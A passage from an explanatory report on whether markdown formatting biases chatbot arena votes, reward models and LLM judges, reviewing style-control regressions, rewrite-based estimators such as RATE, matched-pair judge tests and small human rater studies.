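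The number of turns doesn't measure attention, though, and voters chose for themselves whether to continue, for reasons that may relate to formatting. A person impressed by a well-organised answer may vote for it immediately, which would leave mostly people who were less impressed by formatting in the longer conversations. Others may continue because the question is hard, both answers were poor, or they enjoy testing models. Such people could weigh formatting differently from the start, so the difference between the groups does not show that a longer conversation would make a voter care less about bold text.

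The counting method may also contribute to the contrast. In longer conversations, the researchers added up the bold phrases from all the visible answers. A lead of ten bold phrases is easier to notice in one short answer than across five long ones, so the same lead could have a smaller effect. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers added up length in the same way, and its effect in the full model fell only from +10.9% to +7.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Controlling for subject also didn't remove the contrast.

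Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomly adding formatting to some answers and removing it from others, in short and long conversations, which would settle whether formatting causes voters to prefer an answer. They predict a larger effect in single-turn comparisons.

### Did style control improve the ranking?

Controlling for formatting changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models by more than chance would explain. The adjusted ratings correlated at 0.985 with the originals, so the broad order stayed much the same, but some models moved many places. Mistral Small fell from ninth to 33rd and Mistral Large from third to 24th, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th and o4-mini from 76th to 63rd.

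Many of the ratings are close together, as on Arena. As of 16 June 2026, compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* puts the 15 models ranked 11th to 25th within 21 points of one another. A 19% improvement in the odds of winning a vote is worth about 30 points, which is more than that range.

Rank changes on the public leaderboard were larger, partly because it controls for length as well as formatting. On 27 July 2026, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Someone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model may find the adjusted ranking more believable, but as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, that expectation comes from prior beliefs and other evaluations, so it isn't independent evidence.

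They looked for such evidence in capability benchmarks, which have right and wrong answers that don't depend on taste. If formatting only distorts votes, removing its influence should bring the arena's ranking closer to the models' order on these benchmarks. The table shows the correlation between each version of the Compar:IA ranking and each benchmark, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

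| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

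The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability, is the most useful row because it covers the most models. Formatting control lowered the correlation slightly there and on the other six benchmarks, and the full model lowered it further on most of them. None of the drops from formatting control is large enough to rule out chance, and because the benchmarks share many of the same models, the seven drops are much weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. Formatting control did not make the ranking a better guide to capability, but these results don't show that it made the ranking worse.

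The test also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved so far on the public leaderboard, because neither had a matching entry in the Epoch index. Benchmarks of science, mathematics and coding may also have little to do with what people want from a chatbot. A model could be excellent at explaining a tax form but poor at graduate physics, and a ranking that rewarded clear explanations would look wrong on this test.

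When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their ranking with LMArena's, controlling for formatting raised the correlation slightly in all four comparisons, though these increases could again be due to chance. The largest increase, 0.072, was against LMArena's style-controlled French ranking. Some of that agreement is expected, since both rankings then include a similar adjustment.

### Bias or quality

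Zilinskas and colleagues give two interpretations of their results. Presentation may sway voters independently of content, in which case style control removes a bias. Scale AI roughly takes this view, describing its controls as a way to make ratings reflect underlying capabilities rather than superficial presentation. Alternatively, stronger models may organise their answers more clearly because the answers are better, in which case style control removes a sign of real quality.

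Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Models that formatted more had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because good models format well, or equally because formatting wins votes, which determine the ratings. Bold text had its largest effect among the lowest-rated third of models, at +20.3%, compared with +13.5% among the highest-rated. Weak models may gain more from looking organised, or their clearly organised answers may be the ones they got right.

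The benchmark comparison is weak evidence against the simplest version of the bias explanation, in which the raw ranking is the true ranking plus a distortion from formatting. The evidence is weak because the samples are small and benchmark questions differ from everyday ones.

A third possibility is that formatting wins votes because it makes answers easier to read. Style control would then remove a real benefit from the scores, even though the regression had correctly identified formatting as the cause. Vote data can't distinguish this case from one in which formatting only makes an answer look careful, because the votes would be the same.

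Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation. They also recommend that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers to show whether the markup itself changes votes.

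## Reward models and LLM judges on answers that differ only in formatting

Researchers have run the experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, but with AI judges, which can compare hundreds of matched pairs quickly and cheaply. Formatting alone often changes the judges' verdicts. Some pick the formatted version almost every time, others show almost no preference, and at least one prefers text without bold. The reliability of these results depends partly on how the researchers made the pairs.

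### Stripping and rewriting

The simplest way to make a matched pair is to take a formatted answer and delete the markdown symbols, which a short program can do without changing any words. This works well for bold text, because a sentence still reads normally without its asterisks.

Formatting is harder to remove from lists. The bulleted basil answer would still be readable because each bullet is a full sentence, although its header would become a stray line of three words. But if a model lists five countries that start with S, removing the numbers and line breaks leaves "Spain Sweden Switzerland Syria Serbia". A judge that picks the list over this may only be rejecting broken prose. Someone writing the answer as a sentence would have added commas and an "and".

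Stripping also measures only the effect of removing formatting, which may differ from the effect of adding it.

The alternative is to have a language model rewrite a formatted answer as plain prose, or the reverse. The result reads naturally, but the model may also fix typos, shorten sentences or add a heading that summarises the paragraph below it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to put a maths solution into textbook format, with explicit step labels, while keeping the same steps and any errors. Step labels are new words that may make the reasoning easier to follow, so even a model that follows this prompt exactly changes more than the layout.

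Either method can introduce errors. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the version with bold text and numbering is missing a sentence from the plain version.

### Correcting for what the rewriter changes

Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to deal with the unintended changes a rewriter makes. It compares two rewritten texts instead of a rewritten text and an original.

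Let x be the question, y the original answer and R the reward model's score. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of the answer with formatting, and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite without it. If the original is plain, the obvious estimate of the effect of formatting is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y)

RATE replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In other words, the language model adds formatting and then takes it out again, and RATE compares the scores of the two results. If the original has formatting, the model first removes it and then puts it back:

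R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

The final estimate is the average of these differences over all the answers.

In this example with invented numbers, a reward model adds 0.5 points for formatting and deducts 1 point for typos. The rewriter fixes typos whenever it rewrites a text, even though nobody asked it to. Both originals in the table contain typos.

| | Plain original | Formatted original |
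|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Score of the rewrite | 3.5 (formatted) | 3.0 (plain) |
| Score of the rewrite of the rewrite | 3.0 (plain) | 3.5 (formatted) |
| Estimate from a single rewrite | 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 | 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 |
| RATE estimate | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 |

When the original is plain, a single rewrite makes formatting look three times as valuable as it is. When the original is formatted, a single rewrite makes formatting look harmful. RATE gives the right answer in both cases because neither of the texts it compares has typos.

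Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. One is that the rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction, so the rewriter must be as likely to fix typos when it adds formatting as when it removes it. The other is that the effects on the score add up, so fixing a typo changes the score by the same amount in a formatted answer as in a plain one.

The researchers tested RATE on a feature that should make almost no difference to scores, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The scores came from a reward model called FsfairX. The researchers put typos only into the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change the openings. In one example, GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would suggest a 2-point penalty for starting with a vowel. A second rewrite restored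 the vowel opening and the score stayed at −5.6, so RATE, which compares the two rewrites, correctly estimated no effect. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from the truth, while RATE's stayed near zero.

The correction also changed conclusions about widely used reward models. Simply comparing long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

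The RATE paper estimated the effects of length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment on these models, but not of formatting. RATE may suit formatting less well, because it assumes that a rewrite makes the same unintended changes whether it adds or removes an attribute, which is doubtful here. A model that adds formatting tends to add headings and labels, while a model that removes it has to add connecting words such as "first" and "also". These differences between the two texts that RATE compares would remain in the estimate.

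### Bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues had seven small open models answer questions from Arena users, then stripped a particular pattern from answers that contained it. They made 200 pairs of original and stripped answers for each of six patterns: bold text, lists, links, emoji, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure". Seven judges of different kinds then compared the answers in each pair. The table shows how often each judge chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

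| Judge | How it judges | Bold | Lists | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained to critique answers | 99.25% | 88.75% | 75% |
| Pairwise model | Model trained to compare two answers directly | 97% | 93.5% | 84.75% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model that scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 27% |
| FsfairX | Reward model with a single score | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% |
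| OffsetBias | FsfairX with further training | 77.5% | 84% | 62% |
| Zephyr | Chat model used as a reward model | 37.5% | 50% | 58% |

Zephyr isn't a normal reward model. Its developers tuned it directly on preference data, and Zhang and colleagues scored an answer by how much more likely this tuning had made Zephyr to write it.

With 200 pairs, an indifferent judge would usually choose the formatted answer between 43% and 57% of the time. Six of the seven judges clearly prefer bold text. ArmoRM seems indifferent to lists and prefers answers without links. Zhang and colleagues treat only win rates above 50% as bias, so they describe Zephyr as biased only towards exclamation marks and links. But Zephyr chose the version without bold in 62.5% of pairs, which is also a formatting preference.

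The results for lists are less reliable than those for bold because the paper's own figures conflict. A more detailed table in the same paper shows Zephyr choosing the list 82% of the time instead of 50%, and its figures for GPT-4 Turbo work out to 71% instead of 75.75%. In that table, GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of the list pairs a tie, but when it did prefer one version, it almost always chose the list (44.5% of pairs, compared with 2.5% for the plain version).

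These win rates measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is. Reward models almost never produce ties because they give nearly every text a slightly different score. If bold text raised every score by a hundredth of a point, the bold version would win 100% of matched pairs, yet bold text would hardly ever outweigh a real difference in quality. ArmoRM's 98% is therefore not comparable to the 52 to 59% win rates that regressions on human votes give for formatting, since voters usually compare answers that also differ in content.

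Zhang and colleagues did not test headers, and no later matched-pair test seems to isolate them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) counts headers in 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but only for a correlation analysis, which can't rule out confounders. The evidence that headers in particular help answers win comparisons therefore comes mainly from regressions on votes.

The judges in the table are also old. They date from 2023 and 2024, although Zhang and colleagues presented their paper in July 2025 at ACL, a major conference on language processing. The results are good evidence that formatting alone can sway an AI judge, but not of how much it sways current ones.

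### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik tested newer LLM judges on whole layouts instead of single elements between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content in markdown and in plain prose for 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and creative writing. The five judges could choose either version or call a tie, and a tie was the expected verdict.

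In the original pairs, the markdown version always came first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have seemed to like markdown. Soumik therefore added a copy of each pair in the opposite order and averaged the results. The score for each judge is

share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for prose

The score runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. A score of +0.76 could mean that 88% of verdicts favored markdown and 12% favored prose, or that 80% favored markdown, 4% favored prose and 16% were ties. In both cases, markdown's win rate is 88% if ties count as half a win.

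Soumik measured position and length preferences in a similar way. The position test compared two identical answers, and the length test compared a short answer with a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had padded without adding new facts.

| Judge | Markdown score | Equivalent win rate | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | +0.24 |
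| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 70% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | −0.04 |

No judge had a position score above 0.04, so formatting influenced the judges much more than answer order did, although earlier researchers had worried more about order. Formatting also had more influence than length on four of the five judges. Soumik says this was true of all five, but Llama's score for length is slightly higher than its score for markdown.

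GPT-4o's score of +0.10 comes from 100 verdicts, so a judge with no preference could easily get it by chance. The other four scores are too large for that.

Unlike RATE, Soumik's test doesn't rewrite the answers a second time, and the markdown and prose versions may differ in length or wording. But length alone probably doesn't explain the result. Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly preferred shorter answers, and that preference seems too weak to account for its score of +0.68, whichever version was longer.

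The averages hide large differences between subjects. Each score in the next table comes from only 20 verdicts on ten questions, so small differences mean little.

| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
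| Instruction following | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every maths and factual pair but had no overall preference in creative writing. GPT-4o looks nearly indifferent on average partly because it preferred markdown for some subjects and prose for others. All five judges had their lowest scores, or close to it, in creative writing, where headings and bullets are usually out of place. The French votes followed a similar pattern, with code blocks winning votes for programming and losing them for writing.

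Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to markdown being easier to read on technical questions. If so, they shouldn't be expected to call those pairs ties, and part of the score isn't bias. But most of the judges chose markdown much more often than did two people who compared 30 of the same pairs, who chose it only 57% of the time.

### Prompts that ask for more careful judging

Soumik also tried several ways to make the judges more reliable. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced formatting bias the most, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. At 0.49, Claude would still choose the markdown version about three times out of four.

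Showing the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, changed the scores by at most 0.06. This is expected, because swapping corrects only for a preference for one position, and the markdown moves with the answer.

A more elaborate prompt combined the swap and the step-by-step analysis with separate marks for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. With this prompt, the formatting score fell from 0.40 to 0.35 for Llama and from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude.

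The same prompt, however, raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58% to 69.5% on 400 comparisons from the MT-Bench benchmark, the largest gain for any judge. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without becoming less sensitive to formatting, because most real pairs differ in content and a better prompt can correct many mistakes unrelated to formatting.

None of these prompts told the judge to ignore formatting. Soumik recommends either telling the judge to ignore it or converting all answers to the same layout before judging. Converting the layout doesn't rely on the judge to follow an instruction, but a layout that suits an essay may hurt an answer that needs a table.

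### How far reformatting moves a score

A judge can be sensitive to formatting without favouring formatted answers overall. If reformatting raises one answer's score from 6 to 8 and lowers another's from 8 to 6, the average effect is zero. A matched-pair test would show no preference, but neither score is very trustworthy.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure this kind of instability with

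sensitivity = √( average of (original score − score after the change)² )

Squaring the differences makes rises and falls count equally, so the two answers above give a sensitivity of 2.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as judges on a benchmark of 500 difficult Arena questions. The judges scored the original answers, then scored variants with very similar meanings that a language model had produced. The researchers also ran each judge five times on unchanged answers to see how much its scores varied anyway. They describe the sensitivity to formatting as generally fairly large, with considerable variation between judges.

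This result is weaker causal evidence than the matched pairs. It doesn't show whether the judges preferred more or less markdown, and the variants could include paraphrases as well as layout changes.

Feuer and colleagues propose bias-bounded evaluation, which adjusts a judge's scores without changing the judge. It measures how sensitive the judge is, then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. This makes a random reformatting very unlikely to move the adjusted scores by more than a chosen limit. For QwQ-32B, the adjusted scores had a correlation of more than 80% with the originals.

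The method is a sensible guard against reading too much into small gaps between models, but it probably wouldn't remove a consistent formatting preference. If a judge gives heavy formatters an extra point, pulling the scores together shrinks that advantage and the real differences in quality by the same proportion. Heavy formatters would therefore tend to keep their ranks, and the high correlation with the original scores partly reflects this.

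### Why the judges differ so much

When two answers differ only in bold text, the bold version's win rate ranges from 37.5% with Zephyr as the judge to 99.25% with Skywork-Critic. Some of the spread between studies comes from differences in their tests. In Soumik's units, GPT-4 Turbo would score +0.79 on Zhang and colleagues' bold pairs, while GPT-4o scored +0.10 on markdown and prose. OpenAI may have made its later model less sensitive to formatting, but the two studies also used different pairs and prompts. Within each study, the judges saw the same pairs, so the differences between those judges need another explanation.

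Reward models may differ in how strongly they favour formatting partly because almost all language models learn to recognise it but rely on it to different degrees. *SteerRM* (2026) examined reward models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature responded to the double asterisks of bold text in passages as different as an announcement naming members of staff and an advertisement for a house. Formatting features like this one carried over from one reward model to another, and *SteerRM* attributes the remaining differences to how much each model relies on them.

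Models could have learned to associate markdown with quality before any preference training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points out that much of the best-structured text on the web comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, so developers who filter their training data for quality also select for markdown. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the share of markdown in the training data isn't public. It could explain why most judges favor formatted answers, but not why judges that started from similar web text differ so much in their preferences.

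#### Preference data

Differences in preference data are the best-supported explanation for the spread. Zhang and colleagues report that FsfairX's preferences for bold text and lists match its training data, in which preferred answers contained them more often than rejected ones. They make the same argument for Zephyr, but the match is imperfect. Zephyr chose the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time, even though preferred answers in its data had slightly fewer of them than rejected ones.

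A comparison between closely related models is more convincing because it holds more constant. OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training on data that its developers designed to reduce several other biases. This training lowered the model's preference for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%, which nobody had intended. Both changes are too large to be chance.

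*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second comparison of this kind, in which a language model added attractive formatting to the worse of two answers and removed it from the better one. The study counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong. An older Skywork reward model reversed 46.8% of its correct verdicts, and a newer one reversed 20.4%. Both are based on the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and were about equally accurate on the original pairs, so the newer model's lower rate was not simply due to being better at recognising good answers.

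Zhou and colleagues credit the newer model's larger and better-curated training data, but their comparison can't separate the effects of data quantity, data quality and other changes in training. Their figures may also be generally too low. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better after the changes, and Gemini had the strongest formatting preference of the five models in Soumik's test. The filter probably removed some of the pairs in which formatting was most persuasive.

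Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model a formatting preference by adding a small amount of biased data to its training set, which is direct evidence that preference data can create such a preference.

#### Scoring by separate criteria

Judges may rely less on formatting if they score specific qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, before reaching an overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues say this is why ArmoRM showed no preference about lists. But ArmoRM chose the answer with bold text 98% of the time, so separate scores aren't enough to prevent a formatting preference.

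Better support comes from the training data. GPT-4 labelled two of the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed. For UltraFeedback, it rated each answer on four qualities, and the answer with the higher average counted as preferred. For the other, it chose the better answer directly. Preferred and rejected answers differed less in formatting in UltraFeedback than in the other dataset, and Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, is the only judge in the table that didn't favour bold text. The two datasets also contain different answers, though, so the scoring method may not be the only reason.

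Soumik's mixed results with the combined prompt may be weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem. That prompt asked for five separate marks, but the judge also gave a separate verdict that didn't have to follow from them, whereas UltraFeedback calculated the preference from the ratings. Calculating the verdict from the marks might work better, although formatting could still affect a mark for clarity.

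#### Reasoning before the verdict

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that judges with strong reasoning abilities are harder to sway. When formatting favoured the worse answer, OpenAI's o4-mini reversed 13.7% of its correct verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 17.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 22.1%, compared with 41.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42.2% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. But Kimi K2 Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, had the lowest rate, 12.2%. The weaker judges are also older or much smaller, and were less accurate to begin with. Formatting is less likely to sway a judge that sees a clear difference in quality, whether or not it reasons first.

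Gemini 2.5 Pro is another counterexample, because it reasons before it answers and still had the highest markdown score in Soumik's test. The step-by-step prompt is better evidence, because it changed the instructions while keeping the judge and the answer pairs the same. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 0.16 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.19. Asking for more analysis can therefore weaken a formatting preference, but these reductions were much smaller than the 0.66 gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

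## Human readers on answers that differ only in formatting

An AI judge's preference for formatted answers looks more like a mistake if people don't share it. Few researchers have tested people on pairs of answers that differ only in formatting, and the two clearest results seem to conflict. In one study, most raters preferred the list in about nine pairs out of ten. In the other, two readers chose markdown only slightly more often than prose. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted votes and what they asked people to do.

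### A majority for lists

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features that AI judges might overvalue: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For structure, they had GPT-4o answer 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. They then used RATE to make pairs of answers, so GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in each pair.

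The paper's example is a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer mentions heart health, bones and "improved mood". The structured answer numbers the three benefits and changes the last to "Mood elevation", so paired answers can still differ slightly in wording.

It is also unclear how GPT-4o made the plain versions, because the appendix repeats the prompt for removing flattery where it should give the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying mistake, since that prompt would have left the lists in both versions.

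The raters were 300 people in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. Three of them judged each pair. They could choose a tie and had to explain their choice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues plot how often human readers chose the structured version but don't print the number. They describe it as equal to the rate for the study's four reward models, which was 89.5%. The human rates they print for other features match counts that leave out pairs with no clear majority (33.7% for length is 30 of 89 pairs). If the rate for structure was calculated the same way, the human result would be about 85 of 95 pairs, with a 95% interval from 82% to 94%.

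The raters preferred lists specifically, not just anything GPT-4o added. Under the same instructions, they preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. Their preference for lists is therefore good evidence that formatting can cause people to choose an answer.

The reward models also agreed with the human majority more often on structure than on any other feature. They disagreed in about 15% of pairs by one of the paper's figures and 12.6% by another, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. But this doesn't show that they could predict when people would prefer a list. If people chose the list in 85 of 95 pairs, a program that always chose the list would have disagreed with them in only 10.5%.

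### Individual raters were less consistent

A majority vote can make a preference look stronger than it is. If each of three raters independently has a 75% chance of choosing the list, at least two of them will choose it 84% of the time.

The agreement figures suggest that something like this happened. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 80.7% agreement on structure, counting each pair as 1 if all three raters agreed and 2/3 if they split two to one. Three people choosing at random would average 75% on this measure. The reported score implies that about 40 of the 95 pairs were unanimous and 55 had a dissenter.

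Based on these numbers, individual raters chose the list an estimated 70% to 77% of the time if every dissenter preferred the other version. If some dissenters called a tie instead, and a tie counts as half a win, the rate could be as high as 85%.

Individual raters therefore probably had a weaker preference for the list than the reward models did, even though the majority of raters matched the models. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a chatbot answers one person at a time, and on these figures perhaps a quarter of individual choices were for the answer without the list.

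### Two readers and thirty pairs

Soumik ran a much smaller check on the markdown and prose pairs he had used to test LLM judges. He and a volunteer each read the same 30 pairs, with the markdown displayed as formatted text and the two versions in random order, and chose the answer they would prefer to read and use. Neither called any pair a tie.

One reader chose markdown in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 15, for a total of 34 of 60 verdicts, or 57%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen independently at those rates. A third reader chose the first answer every time, so Soumik excluded those verdicts.

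| Reader or judge | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

According to Soumik, the comparison "confirms this is bias, not a real readability advantage". The data don't support a conclusion that firm.

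His margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, which puts the human rate between 44% and 70%. This range treats the 60 verdicts as independent, so it describes how precisely the study measured these two readers. It is a poor guide to readers in general, because two people are too few to show how much readers differ. An interval calculated from their two individual rates, 63% and 50%, would run from 0% to 100%.

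One of the readers was the study's author. The answers appeared in random order, but he could still see which one was formatted.

The gaps between people and judges also depend on how ties count. Llama's rate is only 17 points above the human rate, which could be due to chance. But Llama called seven ties and chose markdown in 22 of the other 23 pairs. GPT-4o's rate of 53% is close to the human rate, but also to the 50% expected from random choice.

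Even a large gap between judges and people doesn't prove that judges prefer formatting more strongly, since win rates on matched pairs also depend on how consistent the choices are. People with an equally strong preference might choose markdown less often because their choices vary more from one pair to the next. Soumik ran the judges at a setting that keeps random variation low, which makes this explanation more likely.

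The check shows that the Gemini models chose markdown far more uniformly than two people did on the same pairs. It would take more readers to establish that the models prefer markdown more than people generally do, and a different kind of study to find out whether the markdown made the answers easier to read.

### Why the two human results differ

Comparing individual choices instead of majorities shrinks the gap between the studies from 89.5% against 57% to about 75% against 57%. Any of several design differences could explain the rest.

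| | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Soumik |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | More structure, mainly lists | Full markdown or plain prose |
| Questions | 100 short questions from Arena users | 30 from a set covering maths, coding, facts, instructions and creative writing |
| Raters | 300 recruited, three per pair | The author and a volunteer, both on every pair |
| Instruction | Attend to content and formatting, and justify the choice | Choose the answer you would prefer to read and use |
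| Ties | Allowed, but pairs without a majority left out | None recorded |
| Markdown or list preferred | About 89.5% of pairs, by majority | 57% of individual verdicts |

The instructions are probably the most important difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues told raters to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses", which draws attention to the formatting when two answers have nearly the same content. Raters also had to justify their choices in detail and were warned that careless submissions would be rejected. It is much easier to write a detailed reason for preferring a list than for calling two answers equal, which may be why only five pairs ended without a majority.

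The raters' experience may also have mattered. They had all passed Prolific's test for AI evaluation work, and people who do such work regularly may have formed ideas about what a good AI answer looks like. Soumik asked his two readers which answer they would use, which is closer to an ordinary user's choice, though neither had asked the original questions.

The questions also suited formatting to different degrees. A list is a natural answer to a short question about the benefits of exercise. But a fifth of the questions in Soumik's full set were creative writing, where the LLM judges had shown little preference for markdown. His human check had about six pairs per subject, too few to show whether his readers, like GPT-4o, liked markdown for factual answers and disliked it for stories.

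The researchers also used different kinds of formatting. A numbered list is a modest change, while a full markdown version may put headers, bullets and bold text into a short answer, which some readers who like lists may find excessive. The available data aren't enough to separate this explanation from the others.

### Matched pairs and arena votes

Even Soumik's 57% is higher than most estimates for a single markdown element from regressions on arena votes, and the list result is far higher. As with the AI judges, the two kinds of figure aren't comparable, because arena answers also differ in content.

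Suppose a reader scores answers out of ten and gives lists a 0.2-point bonus. The reader is also a little inconsistent, so the score difference between two equally good answers varies by about 0.3 points (one standard deviation) from one occasion to the next. With identical content, the list wins 75% of the time. If the answers instead come from different models and their quality typically differs by 2 points in either direction, the list wins only 54% of the time, because the bonus rarely outweighs the difference in content.

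Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly structure was associated with human preference in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, where the answers differed in many ways. The association was positive but much weaker than in the matched pairs. They suggest that raters notice a feature more when it is isolated.

A win rate on matched pairs therefore overstates how often formatting decides a choice between answers from different models.

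### Rewrites that add more than formatting

Guiming Chen and colleagues compared human and LLM judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). They called one of the biases they studied "beauty", and their benchmark pairs ordinary answers with versions that GPT-4 rewrote with rich formatting.

These pairs are a poor test of formatting alone because the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer, as Shin and Sala (2026), who used the benchmark, point out in *VoirDire*. In their example, the original answer says that night and day occur because the Earth rotates on its axis. The rewrite puts "Earth's rotation" in bold, but it also adds that a place facing the Sun experiences daylight, with a small symbol after "Sun".

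A child would need that addition to understand why rotation produces day and night. Someone who chose the rewritten answer might have liked the bold text, the symbol or the better explanation, and a vote would look the same in each case. Any human preference for the "beauty" versions therefore overstates the effect of formatting if readers valued the extra explanation, and could understate it if they found the explanation unnecessary.

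Shin and Sala used the pairs to test VoirDire, a method for combining the scores of several LLM judges. It measures how the judges react to changes that shouldn't matter, then reduces the influence of those reactions. On a scale of 1 to 10, the simple average of the judges' scores moved by 0.51 points when the answer became "beautiful", and by 0.33 when GPT-4 added references instead. VoirDire reduced these shifts to 0.30 and 0.23. The figures count a fall in score the same as a rise.

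The method also worked about as well against added references when it was calibrated on formatting changes as when it was calibrated on references, keeping 91% to 103% of the benefit. Shin and Sala infer that different surface features may affect judges in overlapping ways. Another possible reason is that both kinds of rewrite add text. In their example of an added reference, GPT-4 also added a new sentence about the 24-hour cycle, so the judges may partly be reacting to extra content in both cases.

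### Testing formatting on real users

None of these experiments involved people who wanted an answer to their own question. In 2024, Li and colleagues hoped to follow their Chatbot Arena analysis with randomised trials. In 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending that arenas run such trials, and the French arena, at least, had apparently not run one.

In such a trial, a visitor would ask a question and see answers from two models as usual, but the site would randomly keep or remove the formatting of one answer. Comparing that model's win rates with and without formatting would show how formatting affects real votes, whatever the model's skill. Visitors would need no special instructions, so nothing would direct their attention to the layout.

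Bold text would be the easiest element to start with because software can remove it cleanly. It was also the strongest formatting feature in the French votes.

The trial would need many more votes than the studies of matched pairs, because the two models' answers would differ in content. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 52%, an arena would need about 9,800 votes in each group, or roughly 20,000 in total. A large arena could collect that many fairly easily, since it is about a seventh of the number of French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed.

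## Formatting added to wrong or weaker answers

A reward model that nearly always prefers the bold version of two answers with the same content may still reject a bold answer that is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving the worse of two answers the heavier formatting.

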